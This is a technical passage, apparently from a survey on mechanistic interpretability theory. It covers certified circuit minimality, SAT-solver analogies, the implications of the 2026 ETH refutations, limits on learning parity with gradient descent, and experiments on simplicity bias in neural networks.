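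Monotonicity does make it possible to prove that a particular circuit is the smallest. A set of components is blocking if removing all of them breaks the network's behaviour. In a monotone network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. In the example with the central town, the input neuron, the output neuron and each of the ten road neurons are blocking on their own. The central town and any outer town together form another blocking set. A faithful circuit therefore needs those 12 neurons and at least one of the two towns, so the circuit with 13 neurons is the smallest. Hadad and colleagues use this duality between circuits and small blocking sets to find circuits with stronger minimality guarantees.

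### Circuits certified by verifiers

Most methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so the result may not hold even for inputs very close to the sample. Hadad and colleagues instead use neural network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no input in a region leads to a forbidden output.

Certifying a circuit involves placing a copy of it beside the network and giving both the same input. The verifier then has to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen tolerance for every input within a chosen distance of the examples. The resulting guarantee covers a continuous region containing infinitely many inputs.

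They also ask for a second guarantee, that the circuit works for all the values that the components outside it take as the network's input varies over a region, rather than with those components fixed at zero or at an average. The verifier can check this with a similar pair of networks, in which the copy receives one input and its removed components take the values they would have on another.

Requiring a circuit to be faithful across a range of values for its removed components can make faithfulness monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are restored. This holds if the requirement covers every combination of values within ranges that include everything the removed components could compute. A restored component then computes a value for which the circuit was already required to be faithful.

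The phrase "in any combination" is necessary. In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ are always equal, so if their values come from the same input, they cancel and one can remove both. Removing only v₂ fails, because its value may come from an input with a different x₁. If each component may vary independently, the only faithful circuits are {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} and the whole network. The definition is now monotone and greedy removal finds the smallest circuit, but that circuit has five components instead of one. Greedy removal works here because the definition of faithfulness is stricter, not because of training. Under the stricter definition, circuits may be larger and so less useful as explanations.

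Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on standard vision models from the verification literature, using a leading verifier, α-β-CROWN. Even infinitesimal changes to the input could break the circuits found by sampling, while the certified circuits came with a proof for the whole region. This is good evidence that a circuit's success on examples can be fragile in trained networks, but it is not evidence that trained vision networks are monotone under ordinary definitions of faithfulness. Monotonicity concerns every faithful circuit in the network, and certifying one circuit does not show what happens when someone adds components to it.

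Verifying that a circuit is faithful is itself NP-hard for ReLU networks, and greedy removal needs at least one verification per component. Faster verifiers calculate bounds that are looser than the true range of outputs, so they may fail to certify a faithful circuit. When that happens, greedy removal keeps components it could have dropped, so any claim that the final circuit is minimal holds only relative to what the verifier can prove.

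### The comparison with satisfiability

NP-complete problems are not always hard in practice. The best-known example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on formulas from hardware and software design, some with millions of variables. The solvers still fail on other formulas of practical interest.

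Local circuit search benefits from this directly. Because the problem is in NP, a computer can translate it into a satisfiability formula and pass that to a solver. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using such translations to apply well-understood methods to some of the hard circuit problems. The global versions are less suited to this approach because a Σ₂-complete problem has no known short translation into a single satisfiability formula.

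Modern solvers guess values for variables and, when the guesses lead to a contradiction, record a new clause that prevents the same mistake. This saves work, but researchers only partly understand why it saves so much on practical formulas.

Random formulas show how strongly a problem's difficulty can depend on how its instances are generated. When every clause has three variables, the random formulas that seem hardest have about 4.27 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, almost every formula is satisfiable, and with far more, almost none is, so guessing the answer from the ratio is usually right. Nobody has found a comparable measurement that separates networks whose circuits are easy to find from those whose circuits are hard to find.

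Formulas that arise in practice have structure that random ones lack, and one way to describe it is with a strong backdoor. This is a set of variables for which every choice of values leaves a formula in an easy class. A backdoor of five variables reduces a formula to 2⁵ = 32 easy ones. One easy class consists of formulas whose graph is a forest, meaning it has no loops. The graph has a point for each variable and each clause, and a line joins a variable to every clause it occurs in. When the graph is a forest, one can solve the formula quickly by working inwards from the ends.

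Even when a small backdoor exists, finding it can take much more computation than using it. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds a backdoor of size k to forests in time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by 2 to the power 2ᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾. If the hidden constant were 1, the second factor would be 2³², about 4 billion, for a backdoor of five variables, while using that backdoor would mean solving 32 easy formulas. The paper also proves that finding the backdoor is W[1]-hard for a slightly broader class of drawings, which may contain some loops. Similarly, a trained network may have structure that would make its circuits easy to find, but that structure may be hard to find.

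The success of SAT solvers makes it reasonable to hope that hard networks are rare, but that success depended on feedback that circuit research mostly lacks. Anyone can check an assignment that a solver returns, and if the solver runs out of time, its user knows that it failed. If a circuit-finding method returns 200 neurons when 20 would do, nothing in its output shows that a smaller circuit exists. Estimating how often this happens in trained networks would require networks small enough for an exact search, or lower bounds like those from blocking sets.

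### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 a related assumption turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability with at most three variables per clause) needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

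OpenAI released an algorithm faster than this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives its running time as a polynomial times 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). This exponent grows more slowly than n, so no constant c satisfies the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered, with a formal proof in Lean.

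The NP-hardness of circuit search does not depend on ETH. It assumes only that P differs from NP, which remains open, and the new algorithms are still far from polynomial. They also make no difference to any search people can run today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

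The new algorithms change how precisely theorists can describe the computation required. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2 to the power L¹⁻ᵉ, for any fixed e > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponents are smaller than n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

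Brunner and colleagues prove that reductions carry this hypothesis over to other problems with only a small loss in the exponent. Their theorem applies to the road networks above because the standard reduction from 3-SAT to vertex cover produces a map whose size is proportional to that of the formula, and the road network has about one neuron per town and road. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network of N neurons in time 2 to the power N¹⁻ᵉ. This bound is slightly weaker than the one from ETH, which would exclude every exponent that grows more slowly than N.

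The effect on W[1]-hardness is less direct. The conjecture that W[1]-hard problems are intractable is written FPT ≠ W[1], where FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. It is equivalent to the claim that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm. ETH implied a stronger statement, that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time f(k) times n to a power that grows more slowly than k. Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH does not make such consequences false.

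Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that a slightly weaker form of ETH is equivalent to FPT differing from a class called M[1]. The new algorithms also refute this weaker form, which implies FPT = M[1]. But M[1] lies inside W[1], which may be larger. The conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1] therefore remains open, though it can no longer be derived from ETH.

Szeider proposed a hypothesis about cliques in a k × k grid that also implies the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1]. The new algorithms are not known to contradict this hypothesis, but it gives the conjecture only limited support because it is unproved and at least as strong as the conjecture.

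The other reasons for believing FPT ≠ W[1] resemble those for P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch mentions the long failure to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems, but finds it more compelling that a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Clique has a similar role in W[1], since every problem in that class reduces to it. The failure to find an algorithm now seems weaker evidence than it did, because ETH also survived 27 years of attempts. Adolfi and colleagues' results about parameters still hold as conditional statements. A fixed-parameter algorithm for their W[1]-hard circuit problems would give one for Clique.

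## Theory of which functions gradient descent can learn

The hardness proofs for circuits would matter less if training could never produce weights like those of the road networks. Theorists have proved similar limits on training, but these concern which functions a network can learn rather than which circuits it uses to compute them.

### Parity and the gradient

The standard example is the parity function from the first section. Someone picks a random subset S of the n input bits and keeps it hidden, and the learner sees random inputs labelled with the parity of the bits in S. If we write a 1 bit as −1 and a 0 bit as +1, the label is the product of the bits in S.

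Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, note that a network with one hidden layer of modest size can compute any parity. S is also easy to identify from examples. Each example gives a linear equation (in arithmetic modulo 2) about which bits belong to S, so slightly more than n examples are usually enough for Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations. Yet when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with 10n hidden neurons, its accuracy stayed at chance once n was around 30.

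The gradient explains why. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the label, and let the loss be half the average of (p(x) − h(x))². For weight number j, write gⱼ(x) for the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient for the weight is

E[p(x)gⱼ(x)] − E[h(x)gⱼ(x)].

The first term is the same for every S, so all the information about S is in the correlation between h and gⱼ.

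Two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is another parity and equals +1 on half of the inputs. No single function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated ones. The squared correlations of gⱼ with all 2ⁿ parities add up to E[gⱼ²], so their average is E[gⱼ²]/2ⁿ. With two bits, for example, the function that is 1 when both bits are +1 and 0 otherwise equals (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/4. Its correlation with each of the four parities is 1/4, so the squared correlations add up to 1/4, which equals the average of the function's square.

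The part of the gradient that depends on S has an average squared length of at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is the sum of E[gⱼ²] over all weights. Its typical length is therefore at most about G/33,000 for n = 30 and 10⁻¹⁵G for n = 100. This bound holds for any architecture and any fixed weights, so a larger network does not help unless it makes G enormous. Averaging over m examples leaves a random error of roughly G/√m, which shrinks to the size of the part that depends on S only when m is about 2ⁿ, or a billion for n = 30.

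### The statistical-query argument

A tiny signal at every point does not prove that training fails, because, as *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out, the right algorithm could reconstruct S from the gradients on individual examples. A proof therefore has to limit the information available to the learner.

In the statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function q(x, y) of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the data distribution to within an error of τ. It sees no individual examples. A gradient averaged over the whole distribution and computed with limited accuracy is a list of such answers.

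Since y is either +1 or −1, we can write any query as q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x). The average of a does not depend on S, so S affects the query's average only through the correlation between h and b. By the same sum of squares, this correlation exceeds τ in absolute value for at most 1/τ² parities. For every other parity, E[a] is an acceptable answer.

Suppose the learner always receives E[a]. These answers contain no information about S, so the learner makes the same queries whatever S is. (If it makes random choices, we can fix them in advance.) Each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. With n = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, a billion queries rule out at most 10²¹ of about 10³⁰ subsets. The learner must then choose one prediction rule. A rule that is right 51% of the time has a correlation of 0.02 with the label, and a single rule can be that correlated with at most 1/0.02² = 2,500 parities. The learner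 therefore fails to reach 51% accuracy for all but about one subset in a billion.

Unlike the hardness results for circuits, this argument does not assume that P differs from NP. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) prove a similar result for gradient descent with a little random noise in each step. They measure difficulty by cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For parities of k out of 100 input bits, cross-predictability is about 1 in 160,000 when k = 3 and 1 in 17 trillion when k = 10. Noisy gradient descent can learn random k-bit parities only if k stays fixed as the number of input bits grows.

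Abbe and Sandon expect ordinary image labels to be easier to learn, because they correlate with one another and with features that a random network may already compute. For instance, whether a photograph shows an outdoor scene correlates with whether its top left pixel is sky blue. This seems plausible, but they have not proved it.

### Staircases and leaps

A fixed k makes parity learnable, but the cost still rises steeply with the number of bits that the network has to find at once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, illustrate this with two functions of the same four bits, hidden among n inputs:

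A = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and B = z₁z₂z₃z₄.

At the start of training, a term with k bits contributes a gradient of about n to the power −(k − 1)/2 to the weights on those bits. For n = 100, this is about 1 for z₁ but only 1/1,000 for the four-bit product. The network therefore learns z₁ first when trained on A. Once its neurons respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ produces a large gradient on the weights for z₂, and the network learns the remaining bits in the same way. B has no term like z₁ that the network can learn first.

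The leap of a function measures this difference. For each ordering of the function's terms, consider the largest number of new variables that any single term introduces. The leap is the smallest such number across all orderings. A has leap 1, which is called the staircase property, and B has leap 4. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ has leap 2.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning a function with leap L takes about n to the power max(L − 1, 1) steps of stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh example at each step. For n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that means 100 steps for A and a million for B. Each step processes n inputs, so the total time is about n² for A and n⁴ for B.

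In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons and 100 inputs learned a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the previous one. The error fell in stages as the network learned each product in turn. The largest leap is 5, from 9 bits to 14, so the conjecture gives about 100⁴ = 10⁸ steps. For the 14-bit product alone, it gives about 10²⁶ steps.

They prove only part of the conjecture. Their proof covers two-layer networks learning a particular class of functions of Gaussian inputs, under a modified training procedure that treats the layers separately. The conjecture also assumes that the number of relevant variables stays fixed as n grows, and it allows for exceptional coefficients that make a function harder to learn.

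Training on real text seems to follow a similar order. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a language dataset that preserve only interactions among at most a set number of words or word pieces. Transformers learned the low-order interactions first and kept improving on higher-order ones afterward. This result fits the staircase picture but does not test the predicted training times.

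### Sensitivity in transformers

Most of the theory for transformers uses sensitivity instead of leaps. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped on its own, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. With 101 bits, the average is 101 for the parity of all the bits, 1 for a function that copies the first bit, and about 8 for a majority vote, where a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness.

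Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that transformers that are highly sensitive to their input bits are fragile, meaning that slight changes to their weights change their output. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so one bit among n typically shifts the result by about 1/n. To make every bit decisive, the network has to amplify these small shifts. Layer normalisation can do this by dividing activations by a standard deviation close to zero. But then a slight change in the weights changes that standard deviation by a large fraction, which changes the output.

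Their theorem considers a small random change to all the weights of a transformer that is wide relative to its depth and outputs +1 or −1. On long inputs, the average squared change in output is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. This ratio is 1 for parity, but it approaches zero as n grows for majority and for copying the first bit. A transformer that computes parity on long inputs is therefore at an isolated point in weight space, which training is unlikely to find. However, the theorem describes only the loss near a solution and doesn't cover the path that training takes.

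In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the effect of small weight changes grew with input length for parity and was orders of magnitude smaller for the less sensitive functions. But some transformers learned the parity of 25 bits, so the limit does not always hold at short lengths.

Later work has extended or replaced average sensitivity. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues studied functions whose inputs are not just bits and found that lower sensitivity went with better robustness and flatter minima of the loss. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues also connected sensitivity to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after fitting its training data. The 2026 paper argues that average sensitivity has drawbacks as a measure of simplicity and proposes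 noise stability instead, which involves disturbing all the inputs at once.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study inputs with zero sensitivity, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least N to the power (D − 1)/(2L) − 5 such inputs at every sufficiently large input length N, where D is its width and L its number of layers. Parity and copying the first bit have no such inputs, so a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute either function with a fixed margin of confidence on long enough inputs.

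The "long enough" condition matters a great deal. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the bound is about N⁵⁹, which cannot hold until N reaches about 535 because there are only 2ᴺ inputs of length N. In the experiments at moderate lengths, transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit and to compute majority, but failed to learn parity. The theorem also assumes that layer normalisation divides by exactly the standard deviation. Kövér and colleagues prove that if the formula includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero, a transformer with fixed weights cannot compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin on long enough inputs. Results this sweeping are a poor guide to what networks do at ordinary lengths. Low sensitivity persisted in the trained transformers, which is better evidence and agrees with the sampling experiments on simplicity bias.

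A bias towards low sensitivity can also lead training to the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that when noise corrupts the inputs, the best rule for predicting the labels is often less sensitive than the true function. Transformers then tend to fail to learn the true function, even when the noisy data are enough to identify it.

### Initialisation, targets and inputs

Gradient descent can learn parity from some starting points. Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, prove that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn, if it starts from a specially built network. Part of that network serves as memory, and the rest computes what to store there. Each training example changes selected weights by controlled amounts, so training carries out the steps of another algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. One can build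 the network quickly without knowing the target or the data, and the method tolerates small errors in the weights.

This doesn't contradict the statistical-query bound, because each step uses the gradient on a single example, which can contain details of that example that averaging over many would cancel out. The construction stops working when the batches are large enough.

Any theorem about what training cannot produce must assume gradient descent and also restrict the starting weights, the architecture or the accuracy of the gradients. A person can still deliberately construct a network that is a hard case for interpretability, whatever ordinary training produces.

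Restricting only the target function or only the inputs is not enough either. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, first fixes a small ReLU network as the target and allows any distribution of inputs. His result covers learners unaffected by invertible linear changes of the input, such as gradient descent on data rescaled to a standard covariance. A linear change of the inputs can make one target equivalent to another for such a learner, so if it could learn one target under every input distribution, it could learn nearly all targets in the class, including ones believed to be hard. That belief rests on an unproved assumption about random satisfiability formulas. The new algorithms for satisfiability do not contradict this assumption, because it excludes only polynomial-time methods.

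Shamir's other result needs no such assumption. It covers targets that oscillate along an unknown vector w, such as cos(2πw·x), even when the inputs are well-behaved, for example Gaussian. If w is long and the input has many dimensions, the gradient is almost the same for every direction of w. When the learner fits a function of the same form, the loss can have only one maximum and two minima, both correct solutions, and still be almost flat everywhere else. A proof that training succeeds therefore needs assumptions about both the target and the inputs.

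### Learnable but not easy to explain

These theorems rule out some functions that would be hard to explain. For example, if ordinary training can't find the parity of 50 hidden bits, there will be no network to explain that learned it from labelled examples alone. But the impossibility proofs for attribution and circuits don't depend on such functions. The attribution proof needs only a one-variable function with a single bend. The road networks in the circuit proofs just copy their input, and copying one bit has leap 1 and sensitivity 1. Leap and sensitivity depend only on the function a network computes, not on its wiring, so they cannot show whether a trained network's circuits are easy to find.

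No known theorem shows that functions which are easy to learn are also easy to explain. For example, suppose we add 0.01 times each of the 13 shorter products z₁, z₁z₂, and so on up to z₁z₂…z₁₃ to the 14-bit parity z₁z₂…z₁₄. This changes the output by at most 0.13, so flipping any of the 14 bits still reverses its sign, but the leap falls from 14 to 1. The small coefficients would slow training, but according to the conjecture the number of steps would grow far more slowly with n than for the parity alone. The function would still be about as hard to explain, because whether a given bit raises or lowers the output still depends on the other 13.

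Labels can also supply intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on groups of images, each showing one line, to predict the parity of the lines' slopes. Networks that were also trained on the slope of each line learned much faster, while networks without this signal made no visible progress on larger groups. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write down the parity of the bits so far after each new bit. Each step then depends on only the previous parity and the new bit, and the solutions remained robust to small weight changes even for inputs of about 300 bits. A network whose training data include the steps may therefore contain structure that training cannot find from final answers alone.

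Low average sensitivity does give a partial guarantee. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and if its outputs are +1 or −1, the squares of the weights add up to 1. The function's average sensitivity equals the average number of bits per parity, weighted by these squares. If the average sensitivity is 2, parities of more than 20 bits can therefore account for at most a tenth of the total squared weight. However, a function of 100 bits can include about 7 × 10²⁰ parities of 20 bits or fewer, so even an approximate explanation written as a sum of parities could be far too long to use.

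A limit on the maximum sensitivity would be more useful. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* notes that sensitivity measures are polynomially related to decision tree depth, and SHAP scores are provably informative for trees of limited depth. But the results for transformers mostly concern average sensitivity or the least sensitive inputs, and neither limits the maximum. For example, majority on 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, but its maximum sensitivity is 51, and a decision tree may have to read all 101 bits to compute it.

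## Experiments on simplicity bias

The theorems about training mostly concern functions that networks fail to learn. To find out which functions networks favour, researchers can sample weights at random and record the function each sample computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) did this with a network small enough for the same function to turn up many times. The network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output, and it can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions of seven bits.

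### Frequencies of random functions

They sampled up to ten billion networks and ranked the functions from most to least frequent. The function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r), where 89 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, the number of possible functions. The most frequent function therefore made up about 1% of the sample. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made little difference.

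To measure complexity, they wrote each function as the string of its 128 outputs and applied Lempel-Ziv compression, a standard file compression method. The compressor reads through the string and stores each new pattern in a dictionary. A larger dictionary means a more complex function. "Copy the first input" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which takes few entries, while a string of coin flips takes many. All the frequent functions had low complexity. Other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function, gave similar results.

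A network with random weights can still compute a complicated function. If the formula holds at every rank, half of all samples come from the 2⁶⁴ most frequent functions, which are fewer than one in 10¹⁹ of all possible functions, and the other half come from the rest. Most of this is extrapolation, because ten billion samples can check the formula only for roughly the hundred million most frequent functions.

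An argument from information theory explains why frequent functions have to be simple. Someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could, in principle, calculate the probability of every function and assign shorter code words to more probable functions. A function with probability P needs a code word of about log₂(1/P) bits, so one that appears once in 1,000 samples needs about 10. The code word and a description of the architecture together specify the function, so the length of its shortest description, K, is at most log₂(1/P) bits plus a constant.

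No program can compute K in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version with an approximate complexity K̃, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure:

log₂ P(f) ≤ −a K̃(f) + b,

where a and b depend on the architecture but not on the function. The bound works in one direction only. Simple functions need not be frequent, and a network that produced every function equally often would satisfy the bound too. The strong bias of real networks is an experimental finding, not a consequence of the bound.

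### Gradient descent and random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent finds the same functions as drawing weights at random until some fit the data. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 handwritten examples from the MNIST dataset, and stopped each run once the network classified them all correctly. They identified each run's function by the labels it gave to 100 other images, so about 10³⁰ functions were possible.

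They repeated this a million times from different starting weights. Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so for the comparison they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two samples were very similar. The functions found by gradient descent misclassified 1.88% of the new images on average, and the randomly drawn functions misclassified 1.61%. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. Among all the functions that fit the training data, only about one in 10²⁵ makes three errors or fewer on the new images. The samples also matched well for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent.

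If this match held in general, it would help in proving that hard cases are rare, because a theorem about random weights that fit the data is likely to be much easier to prove than one about the path of gradient descent. However, two networks that agree on 100 test images can differ on every other input, and the attribution proofs use such differences away from the data.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. They drew random weights for finite networks and kept those that fit the data, which is feasible only for very small training sets. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the random networks reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%, while networks trained by gradient descent reached 96.3%. An earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues had found almost no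 difference, but Peleg and Hein trace this to badly scaled starting weights, which made training stop improving too early. With those weights, gradient descent reached only 83.6%. Widening the layers improved the trained networks but left the random ones mostly unchanged.

The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They used a random walk through the weight settings that avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often. This makes it possible to estimate how many settings have a given accuracy, even when they are too rare to find by chance. For their basic network on MNIST, with all ten digits, the results were:

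| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap shrank in most of their other comparisons, though for a deeper network on MNIST it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. So the architecture seems to account for a larger share of the bias as the training set grows, and gradient descent for the rest. But a gap of 13.5 points is still too large to treat the two procedures as interchangeable. All these comparisons also require the network to fit its training data perfectly, which a language model cannot do because the same words can continue in different ways.

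### Changing the bias

Testing whether a bias towards simple functions makes networks generalise requires comparing networks that differ in the strength of this bias. Mingard and colleagues therefore varied it in their 2025 paper on an inbuilt Occam's razor. They used ten-layer networks with seven binary inputs and tanh, an S-shaped activation function. Increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakens the bias in these networks but hardly affects it in ReLU networks.

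Each network learned from 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors on them. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker simplicity bias did much worse on the other 64 inputs. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. Since every network fit its training data, the difference on simple targets must come from which fitting function each network found.

Even with the weaker bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions remained about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average is so low that each would still appear only about once in 30 trillion samples. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so each function's probability has to fall about as fast with K to keep the complex ones from dominating. If the probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely.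 The standard networks were close to this point. If the exponent is −0.9K instead, functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

In the paper's published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic". The reply was that larger networks behave the same way, and that a simplified model can capture the essentials, as physicists' simplest models of magnetism do. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, weakening the bias also raised the test error, which partly answers the objection. But those networks were still small, their training sets had at most 5,000 images, and their complexity had to be estimated from how many inputs lie close to a decision boundary.

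In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the network components that cause simplicity bias. They gave random weights to networks with two real-valued inputs and evaluated each one on a grid, which turns its function into a greyscale picture. Smooth pictures consist mainly of low frequencies, so the average frequency measures complexity. Nearly all ReLU networks gave simple pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with tanh or sine activations became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying activations together increased complexity.

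Some components of a transformer push it toward simplicity, and others, such as attention, push it toward complexity because they multiply activations together. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from versions of the language model GPT-2 with random weights and found them fairly compressible. Replacing the activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while using tanh or sine made them more complex.

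The preference persists after training. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers, and the network had to decide whether the remainder of their sum after division by M was at most M/2. With a smaller M, the answer changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks generalised for M = 10 but not for M = 7 or 4, even when they fit the training data perfectly. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of the activations.

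Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular architectures, and a guarantee that depends on it would have to state which architectures it covers. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not rule out a further contribution from gradient descent. Ordinary training also does not always end at the simplest adequate function. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) approximates networks by polynomials and penalises high-degree terms during training. This improved generalisation on image and text tasks, which suggests that training without the penalty had left some unnecessary complexity.

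### Random labels and shortcuts

A preference for simple functions does not stop training from finding complex ones when the data require them. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones. As Valle Pérez and colleagues recount, networks did not take much longer to memorise these labels than to learn the real ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a random labelling contains about 166,000 incompressible bits. Any network that reproduces it must compute a function at least that complex.

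The result rules out a guarantee based only on gradient descent and the architecture. A guarantee would also require the labels to have a simple pattern, and real data may mix simple patterns with arbitrary facts. For example, a network that has memorised a telephone directory has no short and complete explanation, however strong its simplicity bias.

Sometimes the data allow a simpler rule than the one people intended, and a network can learn that rule instead. Shah and colleagues made this problem widely known in a 2020 paper on the pitfalls of simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues demonstrate it with images of digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the intensity of the colour predict the label. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions relied on the colour. Those with a moderate preference learned the digit best, and those with an even weaker preference learned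 it less well.

A network that relies on colour may be easier to explain than one that recognises digits. But an investigator who expects digit recognition may test the explanation only on images where colour and digit agree, and could wrongly conclude that the network recognises digits. Teney and colleagues could tell which feature a network used because they built test sets in which only one of the two predicted the label.

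### Evidence from language models

Nobody can repeat the counting experiments on a full language model, because so many functions are possible that the same one would almost never appear twice. The 2026 studies use less direct measures.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that language models learn shortcuts much as image classifiers do. A familiar phrase, the topic or the grammar may each be enough to predict a word, and learning the easiest of these cues lowers the loss even if the model learns nothing deeper. To counter this, the paper's method is to train a small model briefly to see which examples it learns early, then repeat or rephrase the others in the training data.

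*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* reports that the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on a small subset of their inputs. This is closer to what a guarantee requires than a low Lempel-Ziv score, because testing a network for an effect takes far fewer queries when only a few inputs matter. However, the words that matter may differ from one text to another. Description length is a more direct measure of a language model's complexity, but it usually measures how well the model compresses data or how far its weights can be compressed, rather than the complexity of its function.

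### Simple functions and tangled mechanisms

All the sampling experiments treat two networks as the same if they give the same outputs. This loses little for feature attribution, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP also depend only on the function a network computes. But circuits and causal abstraction depend on the network's internal mechanism, which can be complicated even when the function is simple, as in the road networks.

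Random sampling may even favour complicated mechanisms. It produces a function often when many weight settings implement that function. The simplest way to copy an input uses one neuron per layer and sets every other weight to zero, but weights drawn from a continuous distribution are almost never exactly zero. So nearly every sampled network that copies its input has many other connections, some of which may affect its internal activations without changing the output. Gradient descent might find simpler mechanisms, but comparing the functions it learns with those of random networks cannot show whether it does.

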